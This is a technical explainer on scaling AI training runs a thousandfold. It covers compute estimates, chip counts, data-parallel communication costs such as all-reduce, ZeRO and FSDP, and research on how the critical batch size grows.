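# Engineering bottlenecks in training neural networks a thousand times larger

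## What a thousandfold larger model would require

Large neural networks, including the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text through a long series of small numerical corrections. The arithmetic is simple, mostly multiplication and addition, but there is far too much of it for one processor. Developers so spread each training run over tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, which must exchange results every few seconds or faster. Much of the engineering goes into dividing the work so that the chips spend their time calculating rather than waiting for one another.

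The amount of arithmetic in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At that pace, it would grow a thousandfold in a little over four years. Whether today's methods can scale that far depends on how they work and on what "a thousand times larger" means, since the phrase has two readings that differ by another factor of a thousand.

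### One training step

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a stack of layers, each holding large tables of numbers called weight matrices. These numbers are the model's parameters, and training is the search for good values for them.

Each training step starts with a batch of text, which engineers usually measure in tokens. In the forward pass, the chips turn every token into a vector (a list of several thousand numbers), multiply it by the matrices of each layer in turn, and end with a probability for every possible next token. The loss measures the gap between those probabilities and the token that actually came next. The vectors that pass from layer to layer are called activations, and many of them have to stay in memory until the next stage, which uses them.

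That stage is the backward pass. It runs from the last layer to the first and uses the chain rule of calculus to find the gradient: for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. The chips average the gradient over the whole batch, and an optimizer then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Adam, a common optimizer, also keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its past gradients and one of their squares. The process then repeats with the next batch.

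The forward pass of each step needs the parameters that the previous step produced, so the steps must run in order. More chips can make a step faster or let it process more text, but they cannot start step 500 before step 499 finishes. Some schemes relax this requirement by letting chips work with slightly outdated parameters. OpenAI's overview *Techniques for training large neural networks* (2022) notes that such schemes learn less efficiently and that practitioners generally stay with synchronous training.

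In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many alternative sets of weights, called experts, and a small gating network selects a few of them for each token. The chips must store all of the model's parameters, but only some, the active parameters, are used in computing any given token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active. According to OpenAI, this method allows many more parameters without more computation, and it offers a natural way to use more chips because different experts can sit on different ones.

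### Why one chip is not enough

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single multiplications or additions, in a training run. An Nvidia H100, a 2022 data-center chip that the industry still uses as a reference point, can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. No run reaches that rate, because chips wait for data and for each other, and do some work that is not part of the model's own calculations. Utilization is the share of the peak rate that goes into those calculations, and 40% is a reasonable round figure for a large run.

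A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is large but not exceptional by the standards of 2026, would take one H100 about 7,900 years at 40% utilization.

A single H100 also has too little memory to train a frontier model. In a common set-up with Adam, each parameter takes 16 bytes: two for the parameter, two for its gradient, and twelve for a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, enough for about five billion parameters if it stores no activations. Frontier models have hundreds of times as many parameters.

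The work therefore has to be split across a cluster of chips, as it already was for earlier models. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the network traffic of training, cites reports that GPT-3 used more than 10,000 chips and estimates that GPT-4 used tens of thousands. When the parameters, gradients and activations are spread across different chips, the chips have to send them to each other. The tutorial cites several studies in which this communication takes a significant fraction of training time and, in some configurations, becomes the main bottleneck.

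How much communication between chips slows training depends on where the chips sit. Manufacturers connect small groups of chips with very fast links, forming what is called a scale-up domain. In Nvidia's NVL72, for example, 72 chips in one rack can exchange data almost as if they shared one memory. Slower networks of switches and optical cable connect the racks. Each chip can move roughly ten times as much data per second within a rack as between racks. Engineers dividing a model across chips therefore have to choose which traffic stays inside the rack and which goes over the slower network. The methods for dividing a model differ mainly in how much traffic they create and how much delay that traffic can tolerate.

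### Two meanings of "a thousand times larger"

A short rule ties a model's size to its training compute. In the forward pass each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs twice as much, because every matrix now enters two products: one gives the gradient for the matrix's own parameters, and the other gives the gradient to hand back to the layer before. That adds 4 FLOP. For a model with N active parameters and D training tokens, the total is

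C ≈ 6 × N × D

The rule leaves out the computation that attention uses to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text, but it is accurate enough for planning at ordinary lengths. It applies to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The reinforcement learning that follows has a different mix of computation, because generating practice answers requires only the forward pass, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

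The rule does not specify how to split a budget between N and D. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained several hundred models of different sizes to find the split that gave the lowest loss. They found that both should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter, and built a model called Chinchilla to test this result, which now bears its name. Developers today use much more text per active parameter, partly because a smaller model is cheaper to serve and partly because mixture-of-experts models seem to need more. DeepSeek-V3, one such model, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or 400 per active parameter.

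If the number of training tokens D is a fixed multiple r of the parameter count N, then training compute C is about 6rN². Compute therefore grows with the square of the model's size, whether r is 20 or 400.

At the Chinchilla ratio of data to parameters, a thousand times the compute trains a model only √1000, or about 32, times larger, on about 32 times as much data. 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to train some 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens, and 10²⁹ FLOP is enough to train 29 trillion parameters on nearly 580 trillion tokens.

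Training a model with a thousand times as many parameters on a thousand times as much data takes a million times the compute. The same starting model would grow to 900 trillion parameters, and its training compute would grow to 10³² FLOP.

The millionfold increase in arithmetic assumes that active parameters grow a thousandfold and that training data grows in proportion. A developer who ran out of text and kept D fixed would need only a thousand times more arithmetic, though by the Chinchilla results that is a poor use of compute. A mixture-of-experts model is a better option. Adding experts raises the total number of parameters without raising the active number, so total size could in principle grow a thousandfold with hardly any more arithmetic. Memory and network traffic would still grow.

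Memory grows more slowly than compute on either reading, but the model would still outgrow a single rack. At 16 bytes each, 900 billion parameters need about 15 terabytes, close to the fast memory of one NVL72 rack. The 29 trillion parameters of the model trained with a thousand times the compute need about 460 terabytes, or more than thirty racks, even if the model is dense (without experts). If those 29 trillion were only the active eighth of its parameters, it would need eight times as much memory. The model would therefore have to spread over dozens or hundreds of racks, connected by slower links.

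### What counts as today's size

A thousandfold increase needs a baseline, but companies rarely publish their training compute, and for a couple of years outsiders relied mostly on estimates. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The figure surprised people. It includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to an Anthropic researcher's clarification cited by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*.

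In a reply to backslashN, the commentator Vladimir Nesov argued that the word "most" makes the statement compatible with a higher figure for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5. His revised guess for the earlier Opus 4 series is about 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens per active parameter. Under the 6ND rule, that comes to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below the ceiling. This agreement is not evidence for the guess, because Nesov adjusted it to fit what Anthropic had said.

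As of mid-2026, the largest training run on Epoch AI's list was for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimated that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, based on public information about the previous model, Grok 3, and assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up from there. Estimates for other companies' models can be even less certain. Epoch AI put Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP but labeled the estimate speculative, which by its own definition means the figure could be off by a factor of 30 in either direction.

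A model from mid-2025 still holds the record a year later, although the trend predicts fivefold growth in that time. Secrecy surely explains part of this, but the big developers also stopped making each model larger than the last. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in 2025 that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to keep up the pace of earlier GPT models, and that OpenAI instead used less pretraining compute for it than for its predecessor.

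Larger runs are under way or close. Musk said in April 2026 that seven models were in training at the company's Colossus 2 site in Memphis, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese article on the long-delayed Grok 5. The 6-trillion-parameter model would be twice the size of the base model for Grok 3 and Grok 4. We can't use the 6ND rule to estimate the compute for these models because their active parameter and token counts aren't public. Nesov guesses that a run Anthropic has postponed until January 2027 will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If that is right, it would use three times as much compute as Grok 4, and the baseline for a thousandfold increase will soon rise.

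Training a typical strong model of 2026 takes 10²⁶ FLOP, and the largest public estimate for any model so far is 5 × 10²⁶. A thousand times as much compute would be 10²⁹ to 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

### How many chips

At 40% utilization, an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, or 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP over 90 days, a plausible length for a big run. Dividing each compute target by this number gives the cluster size in H100-equivalents, a unit used here because real clusters mix chips of several generations.

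| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | H100-equivalents for 90 days at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling for most Claude models of 2026 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 |
| The whole of Colossus 2 | 5 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 million |
| 1,000 times the Claude ceiling | 10²⁹ | 32 million |
| 1,000 times Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁹ | 160 million |
| 1,000 times the active parameters of a 10²⁶ model, data in proportion | 10³² | 32 billion |

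Training a model with a thousand times the active parameters, in the proportions that developers now consider sensible, would take 32 billion H100-equivalents (last row). Nobody is going to assemble that many with anything like present technology, so this reading of "a thousand times larger" is not an engineering target for the foreseeable future. A thousand times the compute is far off, but people can plan for it.

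Colossus 2 is the largest AI data center that Epoch AI knows of, at an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If the whole site ran one training job for 90 days, it could do about ten times the compute used to train Grok 4. Reaching 10²⁹ FLOP would take it more than five years, or 90 days with twenty more sites like it. Nine sites the size of Meta's Hyperion, which Epoch AI expects to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, could also do it in 90 days. In practice, no single run gets a whole site. Colossus 2 had seven models in training at once, and it also supplies computing power to Anthropic under agreements that cover about 325,000 Nvidia chips, according to 凤凰网.

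The world had roughly 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Emberson calculated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. At that rate, it would reach 40 to 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. One run of 10²⁹ FLOP would use well over half of that capacity for three months.

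Grok 4 offers a rough check on the estimate of 32 million. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 246 million H100-hours. Together with the compute estimate, this implies 5.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second from each chip, somewhat better than the 4 × 10¹⁴ in the table. At that rate, 10²⁹ FLOP would need 23 million H100-equivalents. The order of magnitude holds, but this is weak support because both inputs are estimates from the same institute and are not independent. The number format matters about as much. An H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so a developer who could train entirely in 8 bits, at the same utilization, would need 16 million.

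Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost $490 million. A run of 10²⁹ FLOP would be 200 times as large. On the same hardware, it would cost about $98 billion and draw about 29 gigawatts for 90 days, while the largest AI data centers today are approaching one gigawatt. Both figures would be lower by the time anyone attempted such a run, because newer chips do more computation per dollar and per watt.

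Using newer chips would also reduce the number needed. Chips 2.5 times as fast as an H100 would cut it from 32 million to 13 million. But each chip would finish its share of a step sooner, so the network would have to deliver the next piece of data sooner to keep the chip from sitting idle.

Most of the difficulty comes from dividing each training step among so many chips. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 2024 on batches of up to 16 million tokens. A run of 10²⁹ FLOP with that batch size and the Chinchilla split of 29 trillion parameters and 580 trillion tokens would need 36 million steps. To finish in 90 days, it would have to complete a step every 0.2 seconds, including a forward and backward pass through the entire model. With 32 million chips, each step would provide only half a token per chip.

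## Data parallelism and the cost of combining gradients

Data parallelism, the simplest way to divide a training step, gives every chip a full copy of the model and a different share of the batch. If the model does not fit on one chip, a group of chips can hold each copy, and the method works the same way between groups.

Every step starts with identical copies of the model. When 128 copies share a batch of 16 million tokens, each runs the forward and backward passes on its own 125,000 tokens and computes a gradient, which has one number per parameter. The gradients differ because the texts differ. The copies average them and each applies the same update, so they all start the next step identical. Because the shares are equal in size, the averaged gradient is the same, apart from rounding, as the one a single enormous chip would compute from the whole batch. In this basic form, the copies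 communicate only to average their gradients.

### The all-reduce

Averaging the gradients requires an all-reduce, in which chips sum their values and every chip receives the total. Communication libraries do this in two phases, because if one chip did all the adding for 128 copies, it would have to receive 127 full gradients while the others waited. *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* (Amer, Karim and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the two phases with four chips.

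With four chips, each chip divides its gradient into quarters. The first phase, the reduce-scatter, leaves chip 1 with the sum of all the first quarters, chip 2 with the sum of all the second quarters, and so on. In the second phase, the all-gather, the chips pass these summed quarters around until each has all four. The chips often form a ring, in which each sends data only to the next. During the reduce-scatter, each chip adds its own values to the quarter it receives and sends the result on. This phase takes three rounds, and the all-gather takes three more.

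Each chip has then received six quarters, or one and a half gradients. With N copies and P parameters, each phase takes N − 1 rounds and delivers P/N numbers per round, which gives

numbers received per chip = 2 × P × (N − 1)/N

That is 1.5 numbers per parameter for four copies, 1.98 for 128 copies and 1.9998 for 12,800. With many copies, the figure is close to two and barely depends on how many there are. Engineers call each stored number a word, so they usually summarize this as two words per parameter, or four bytes in 16-bit arithmetic.

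Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) showed in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, with a short counting argument, that no schedule can beat this. Suppose each of N chips holds one value for a single parameter, and each message carries one partial sum. No chip can have the full total until at least N − 1 messages have arrived across the network. The other N − 1 chips must then each receive at least one more message, so the total is at least 2(N − 1) messages, an average of 2(N − 1)/N per chip. The one exception they note is to have the network's switches do the adding, which can roughly halve what each chip has to receive.

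The amount of data the copies exchange to combine gradients also does not depend on how much text each copy processes, because a gradient contains the same number of values whether the copy has read a thousand tokens or a million.

### Dividing the memory among the copies

Plain data parallelism wastes memory because every replica of the model stores all 16 bytes per parameter that mixed-precision training with Adam requires. Twelve of those bytes hold the optimizer state, which consists of the two running averages and the 32-bit copy of the parameters.

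*ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) proposed dividing all 16 bytes per parameter among the copies, in three cumulative stages. The table gives the paper's figures for a model with 7.5 billion parameters on 64 chips.

| Stage | What the copies divide | Bytes per parameter on each of N chips | Memory per chip | Words received per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain data parallelism | Nothing | 16 | 120 GB | 2 |
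| ZeRO 1 | Optimizer state | 4 + 12/N | 31.4 GB | 2 |
| ZeRO 2 | Optimizer state and gradients | 2 + 14/N | 16.6 GB | 2 |
| ZeRO 3 | Optimizer state, gradients and parameters | 16/N | 1.9 GB | 3 |

The first stage adds no traffic because the optimizer runs between the two halves of the all-reduce. After the reduce-scatter, each chip has the summed gradient for one slice of the model. It needs the optimizer state for only that slice, which it then updates. An all-gather distributes the new parameters, whereas plain data parallelism would distribute the summed gradients at this step. In the second stage, each chip also discards the rest of the gradient as soon as the reduce-scatter has used it.

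The third stage needs more communication, because a chip can't compute with parameters it doesn't have. *PyTorch FSDP* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's version, fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), which handles the model in units of a few layers. For each unit in the forward pass, the chips gather its parameters from one another, compute, and then discard the slices that belong to other chips. In the backward pass, they gather the parameters again, compute the gradients and reduce-scatter them. The two gathers and one reduce-scatter move three words per parameter, 50% more than plain data parallelism, but each chip needs room only for its own slice and the largest single unit.

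With full sharding, memory is no longer much of an obstacle, even if "a thousand times larger" means a thousand times the parameters. Scaling up a trillion-parameter model that much gives 10¹⁵ parameters, which need 16 petabytes of state. AMD's MI300X chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, according to *Chopper* (2025), a study that profiled training on it. Holding the state would take about 83,000 of these chips, not counting memory for activations. The online textbook chapter *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* counts only 10 bytes per parameter because it leaves out the gradient and the 32-bit copy, and by that count 52,000 chips would be enough. Clusters of either size already exist. If "a thousand times larger" instead means a thousand times the compute, the model would have 29 trillion parameters and need only about 2,400 chips.

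However small its slice of the model, each chip still has to receive the entire model twice per step and take part in reducing the entire gradient. At two bytes per parameter for each of these three transfers, a model of 10¹⁵ parameters requires 6 petabytes of traffic per chip per step. Over a link that carries 50 gigabytes a second, typical for an H100 cluster, one step would take at least 33 hours. A step of the 29-trillion-parameter model would take almost an hour, while a 90-day run with Llama 3's batch size would allow only 0.2 seconds per step.

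Hybrid sharding, an intermediate arrangement, avoids much of the traffic on slow links. The chips in each server split a full copy of the training state among themselves, and each chip then all-reduces only its own slice with the matching chips in other servers. By Zhao and colleagues' formulas, with eight chips per server, the traffic leaving a server is an eighth of that under plain data parallelism and a twelfth of that under full sharding. But the group of chips sharing a copy must be large enough to hold the whole training state. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta used hybrid sharding for Llama 4 with groups of about 4,000 chips. Each group trained a full model and all-reduced with the other groups only at the end of each step.

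### Hiding the traffic behind the arithmetic

The chips can compute while the network transfers data, so they don't have to wait for all of this data. The backward pass finishes the last layer's gradient first, and the network can combine that gradient with those of the other copies while the chip works on the preceding layer. FSDP similarly fetches the next unit's parameters while the chip computes with the current unit. If communication and computation overlap completely, a step takes as long as the slower of the two instead of their sum.

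Overlap works best with big transfers, because every operation has a start-up delay. Zhao and colleagues gathered about a billion numbers in pieces of different sizes and found that total time rose rapidly once the pieces fell below 33 million numbers. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes the same problem in training the Apertus model on up to 4,096 chips. The engineers fused many small gradient exchanges into fewer large ones. Transfers can also be too large, though, because a transfer cannot start until the chip has computed everything in it.

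No amount of scheduling helps once the network takes longer than the arithmetic. The chapter on parallelizing a transformer derives the point at which this happens. In the backward pass a chip performs 4 FLOP for each of its parameters and each token its copy processes, and the all-reduce brings it 4 bytes for each of its parameters. The parameter count cancels out. The traffic stays hidden as long as

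tokens per copy > chip speed / network speed

with speeds in FLOP and bytes per second. For an H100 that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second over a 50-gigabyte link, the limit is 8,000 tokens. A chip 2.5 times as fast on the same link would need 20,000.

Full sharding moves 50% more data than plain data parallelism but has the same limit, because its extra gather runs during the forward pass, when the network would otherwise be idle. The limit is higher for mixture-of-experts models, because they combine gradients for all their parameters but only the active ones add computation that can overlap with that communication. At DeepSeek-V3's ratio of total to active parameters, the limit rises 18-fold, to about 145,000 tokens per copy.

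Google's TPU v5p chips have faster links to one another, and using all of those links lowers the limit to 850 tokens per chip. A full pod of 8,960 chips then needs a batch of only 7.6 million tokens, so the chapter concludes that pure data parallelism is fairly hard to bottleneck. That is right for one pod, but 32 million such chips, each with its own share of the text, would need a batch of 27 billion tokens.

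### Adding copies at a fixed batch size

The Llama 3 training run shows how much slack a real run has. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained a dense model of 405 billion parameters on 16,384 H100s, with batches of 16 million tokens. Each chip sustained 400 trillion FLOP per second and had a 50-gigabyte-per-second link. Meta trained 128 copies of the model in parallel, each spread over 128 chips, so each chip handled about 3.2 billion parameters.

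One step takes 6 × 405 billion × 16 million, or 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The cluster performs 6.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, so the computation lasts about 6 seconds. The gradient traffic per chip is two 2-byte words for each of 3.2 billion parameters, or 12.7 gigabytes, which takes about 0.25 seconds. Meta summed gradients in 32-bit numbers, so the true figure was probably nearer 0.4 seconds. The chips can easily do this transfer during the backward pass.

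Suppose Meta had wanted to finish sooner and had added copies while keeping the batch the same.

| Copies | Chips | Tokens per copy | Computation per step | Gradient traffic per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 16,384 | 125,000 | 5.9 s | 0.25 s |
| 2,000 | 256,000 | 8,000 | 0.38 s | 0.25 s |
| 12,800 | 1.6 million | 1,250 | 0.06 s | 0.25 s |

With 100 times the copies, each has a hundredth of the text to process, and the computation shrinks to 0.06 seconds. The traffic stays the same because each chip still has 3.2 billion gradients to combine, so the step would take a quarter of a second even with perfect overlap. A hundred times as many chips would make training at most 24 times faster, and utilization would fall from 41% to about 10%. Beyond about 2,000 copies, the traffic takes longer than the backward pass.

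To keep 12,800 copies of the model busy, Meta would also have had to cut each sequence into pieces, because Llama 3 trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens and a batch contained only about 2,000 of them. The copies would then have had to exchange additional data to compute attention, which compares tokens within a sequence.

Llama 3's training stayed far from this limit. When Meta doubled the copies from 64 to 128 at a constant batch size, utilization fell from 43% to 41%, which its engineers attributed to each copy's smaller share of the batch. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues, 2024) reports a more extreme test on a smaller model. With the batch fixed at 32 sequences, going from 16 H100s to 256 cut utilization from 40% to under 15%, even with the best layout found for each number of GPUs. A batch that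 small exaggerates the effect, but the direction is consistent with the arithmetic.

In their other main experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with FSDP and let the batch grow with the cluster, so that every chip always had two sequences of 4,096 tokens. From 128 chips to 2,048, throughput per chip fell by 37%, although under the simple theory both the traffic per chip and the speed should hardly change. Each chip's power draw fell by only 6%.

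The account so far leaves out latency, the minimum delay of each message. A ring all-reduce among N chips needs 2(N − 1) sequential transfers. For 12,800 copies at 10 microseconds per transfer, the delays total about a quarter of a second. At the time, Nvidia's communication library offered only ring algorithms for the gathers and reduce-scatters in FSDP, and with 8,192 tokens per chip there was little computation to overlap with the delays. Si and colleagues replaced the ring for these operations with methods that double the distance covered in each round. With these methods, 12,800 copies would need only about 28 rounds to exchange the same volume of data.

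Overlap also slows computation in a way the formula leaves out, because the communication software uses some of the chip's own processors. *The Endgame of FSDP Communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured a reduce-scatter running beside a matrix multiplication whose 128 blocks of work would normally all run at once. The reduce-scatter forced 12 blocks to wait for a second round, and the multiplication took 69% longer. Limiting the reduce-scatter to fewer processors cut the slowdown to 2.7% but made the transfer take four times as long. The paper's own software, which moves most of the work to dedicated copying hardware and the network switches, held the slowdown to 2.9% with almost no loss of transfer speed. On 64 chips it shortened training steps by up to 27% compared with standard FSDP. Better software can therefore remove part of today's overhead, but the two words of communication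 per parameter remain.

A run with a thousand times the compute, on 32 million H100-equivalents, could divide a batch the size of Llama 3's among about 2,000 copies of the model at 8,000 tokens each, so each copy would have to be spread over 16,000 chips. Developers could combine gradients less often, as some do between distant sites. They could also use a larger batch to support more copies, but beyond a certain size, enlarging the batch no longer reduces the number of training steps in proportion.

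## The critical batch size

The critical batch size is the size beyond which larger batches bring diminishing returns. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but the extra accuracy helps less and less. The faster the critical batch size grows with the scale of a run, the fewer sequential steps the run needs.

### Why larger batches stop helping

Ideally, each step would follow the true gradient, averaged over all the text the model might learn from, but a batch provides only an estimate. The gradients of individual examples point in different directions, and averaging cancels some of the differences. With n independent examples, the typical error of the average is proportional to 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many examples.

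McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out what this accuracy is worth in a single step. Suppose the optimizer moves the parameters along the estimated gradient by a step of size ε. On average, the loss falls by ε|G|², where G is the true gradient, but it also rises by

½ε² × (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

Here B is the batch size, H describes how the loss surface curves, and Σ measures how much the gradients of individual examples vary. The first term in the bracket is the overshoot that happens even with a perfect gradient, because the surface curves away from a straight line. The second is the damage done by noise, and only this one shrinks as the batch grows. With the best step size for each batch, the loss falls by

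ΔL(B) = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = tr(HΣ) / GᵀHG

ΔL_max is the improvement from a noiseless gradient, and B_noise is the gradient noise scale. If the loss surface curved equally in all directions, the noise scale would simplify to tr(Σ)/|G|², the total variance of the individual gradients divided by the squared length of the true gradient.

Suppose the noise scale is 4 million tokens.

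| Batch (tokens) | Progress per step, as a share of the maximum | Progress per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 11% | 22% |
| 1 million | 20% | 20% |
| 4 million | 50% | 12.5% |
| 16 million | 80% | 5% |
| 64 million | 94% | 1.5% |

Doubling the batch from 500,000 to 1 million tokens almost doubles the progress made per step. Quadrupling it from 16 million to 64 million increases progress per step by less than a fifth, while each step uses four times as much computation.

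### What a larger batch costs

In 2019, Christopher Shallue and colleagues at Google described the same behavior after measuring how many steps various networks needed to reach a target at different batch sizes. They distinguished three regimes. In the first, perfect scaling, doubling the batch size halves the number of steps. In the second, diminishing returns, doubling it saves less than half of them. In the third, maximal data parallelism, a larger batch saves no steps. The boundaries between the regimes differed greatly from one task to another.

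The formula for a single step produces a smooth curve through all three. For a whole run to a fixed loss, McCandlish and colleagues derived a relation between the tokens processed, D, and the steps taken, S:

(S/S_min − 1) × (D/D_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the number of steps a run needs with an unlimited batch, and D_min is the number of tokens it needs with a very small one. The critical batch size is D_min/S_min. At that size, a run needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens. At four times that size, it needs 2.5 times as much computation as at the critical size and saves only 37.5% of the steps.

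In tests ranging from digit recognition to the video game Dota 2, the critical batch size varied from 20 images to at least 10 million game observations. The noise scale predicted the critical batch size to within about an order of magnitude. The noise scale also grew tenfold or more during a typical run, because the true gradient shrinks as the model improves while the variation between individual examples' gradients stays about the same. Small language models of different sizes had similar noise scales when they reached the same loss.

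### Growth with compute or growth with data

These early experiments did not establish how the limit grows as runs get larger. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph inferred an answer without running new experiments. To improve a model, a batch must contain enough text to reveal errors in the model's predictions, and smaller errors require more text. Similarly, detecting the bias of a coin that lands heads 55% of the time takes about four times as many flips as detecting the bias of one that lands heads 60% of the time. They therefore conjectured that the noise scale is inversely proportional to the reducible loss, the part of the loss that a perfect model would eliminate. Under the Chinchilla results, reducible loss falls roughly as compute^(−1/6), so the critical batch size should grow as compute^(1/6).

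In 2024, Bi and colleagues at DeepSeek searched for the best batch size and learning rate (the setting that controls step size) in small runs. They fitted a power law for the batch size in tokens, 0.292 × compute^0.327, which grows twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. But their law describes the batch size that gives the lowest loss for a given compute budget, and a developer who wants to finish training sooner may reasonably use a larger one.

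Both laws use compute, which combines model size with the amount of data. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) separated the effects of the two. They trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and defined the critical batch as the largest one that needs at most 20% more steps than perfect scaling would predict. When model and data grew together, the critical batch grew as the 0.47 power of model size. When the data stayed at 3 billion tokens and only the model grew, the exponent dropped to 0.087. When they trained a 302-million-parameter model on more data, the critical batch grew about as much as it had when both grew.

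They also gave a theoretical reason. As some kinds of network become wider, their training behavior approaches a limit, and past that point extra width can't change the critical batch size, though more data can still raise it. In a simple regression problem where noise is the main source of error, they proved that the critical batch size grows as the amount of data raised to a power between 0 and ½.

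Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, reached a similar result by another method. For each batch size, they trained models on several amounts of data, fitted a curve of loss against data, and used it to estimate how many tokens would be needed to reach the same loss. The critical batch size grew roughly as data^0.5 and the optimal batch size as data^0.4, and neither depended separately on model size. Their critical batch size exponent for the smaller runs, 0.46, almost matches Zhang and colleagues' 0.47, although the two groups used different text, architectures and learning-rate schedules.

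Both studies are evidence against the premise behind the 1/6 law, that reducible loss determines the critical batch size. If it did, a larger model trained on the same data should tolerate a larger batch, because it reaches a lower loss. Zhang and colleagues found very little such increase. When Bergsma and colleagues plotted critical batch size against loss, models of different sizes fell on different lines.

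*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) models the loss as a sum of separate terms for model size, batch size and number of steps. Schaipp fitted the formula to data from Li and colleagues, who had used nearly a million chip-hours to vary all three. In the fitted formula, the optimal batch size grows as data^0.57, faster than Bergsma and colleagues found. The formula also reproduces Zhang and colleagues' finding that data matters much more than model size, though its assumptions make that less surprising. It estimates that a perfect model would have a loss of about zero, which is impossible for human language, so it doesn't capture the effect of model size well.

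### A plateau, and curves that cross

In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how the critical batch size changes during a training run. They took checkpoints of the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, and continued training from each one for 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes. They then found the largest batch size that kept the loss within 0.01 of the loss at smaller batch sizes. In both models, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly, and leveled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens.

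A plateau is hard to reconcile with continued growth as the square root of the data. If the limit stays at 17 million tokens for the rest of training, a longer run spends more of its time at the plateau but never gets beyond it. Merrill and colleagues say it is unclear whether their curves are consistent with the square-root law. Their method may also understate the limit late in training. A window of 2 billion tokens allows only about 60 steps with a batch of 8,192 documents, and the optimizer needs some of those steps to recover from the change of batch size. They acknowledge that a longer window could give higher estimates.

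The noise scale measured for OLMo was several orders of magnitude smaller than the critical batch size. The original theory assumes plain gradient descent and equal curvature in all directions, while OLMo's training used an optimizer that rescales each parameter's update. The noise scale explains why a limit exists, but developers can't rely on its raw value to choose a batch size for a language model.

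Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found a more basic departure from the theory. Many developers now hold the learning rate constant for most of a run and lower it at the end. During the constant phase, small batches needed less data to reach a high loss, as the theory predicts, but larger batches needed less data to reach a low loss. Zhou and colleagues concluded that reaching a given loss requires a minimum batch size, and that both this minimum and the most data-efficient batch size grow as training continues. However, they used the same learning rate for every batch size, whereas the original theory assumes that the rate is tuned separately for each. Smaller batches usually need a lower learning rate, so the shared rate may have put them at a disadvantage and caused some of the reversal.

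### Why the measurements differ

Some of the conflict comes from differing definitions. McCandlish and colleagues, followed by Bergsma and colleagues, define the critical batch size as the one at which a run needs 100% more data than the minimum. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at 20% more than the minimum. On the same curve, the two definitions give batch sizes about a factor of five apart, so only the exponents can be compared across these papers.

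The optimal batch size differs from the critical batch size. The relation between steps and data implies that a batch of one example would use data most efficiently, but in practice very small batches make the loss worse. Bergsma and colleagues found that, for models in the usual size range, DeepSeek's formula mostly gives values between the optimal and critical batch sizes from their own work. DeepSeek's recommendations may therefore be sound even if compute is the wrong variable to base them on.

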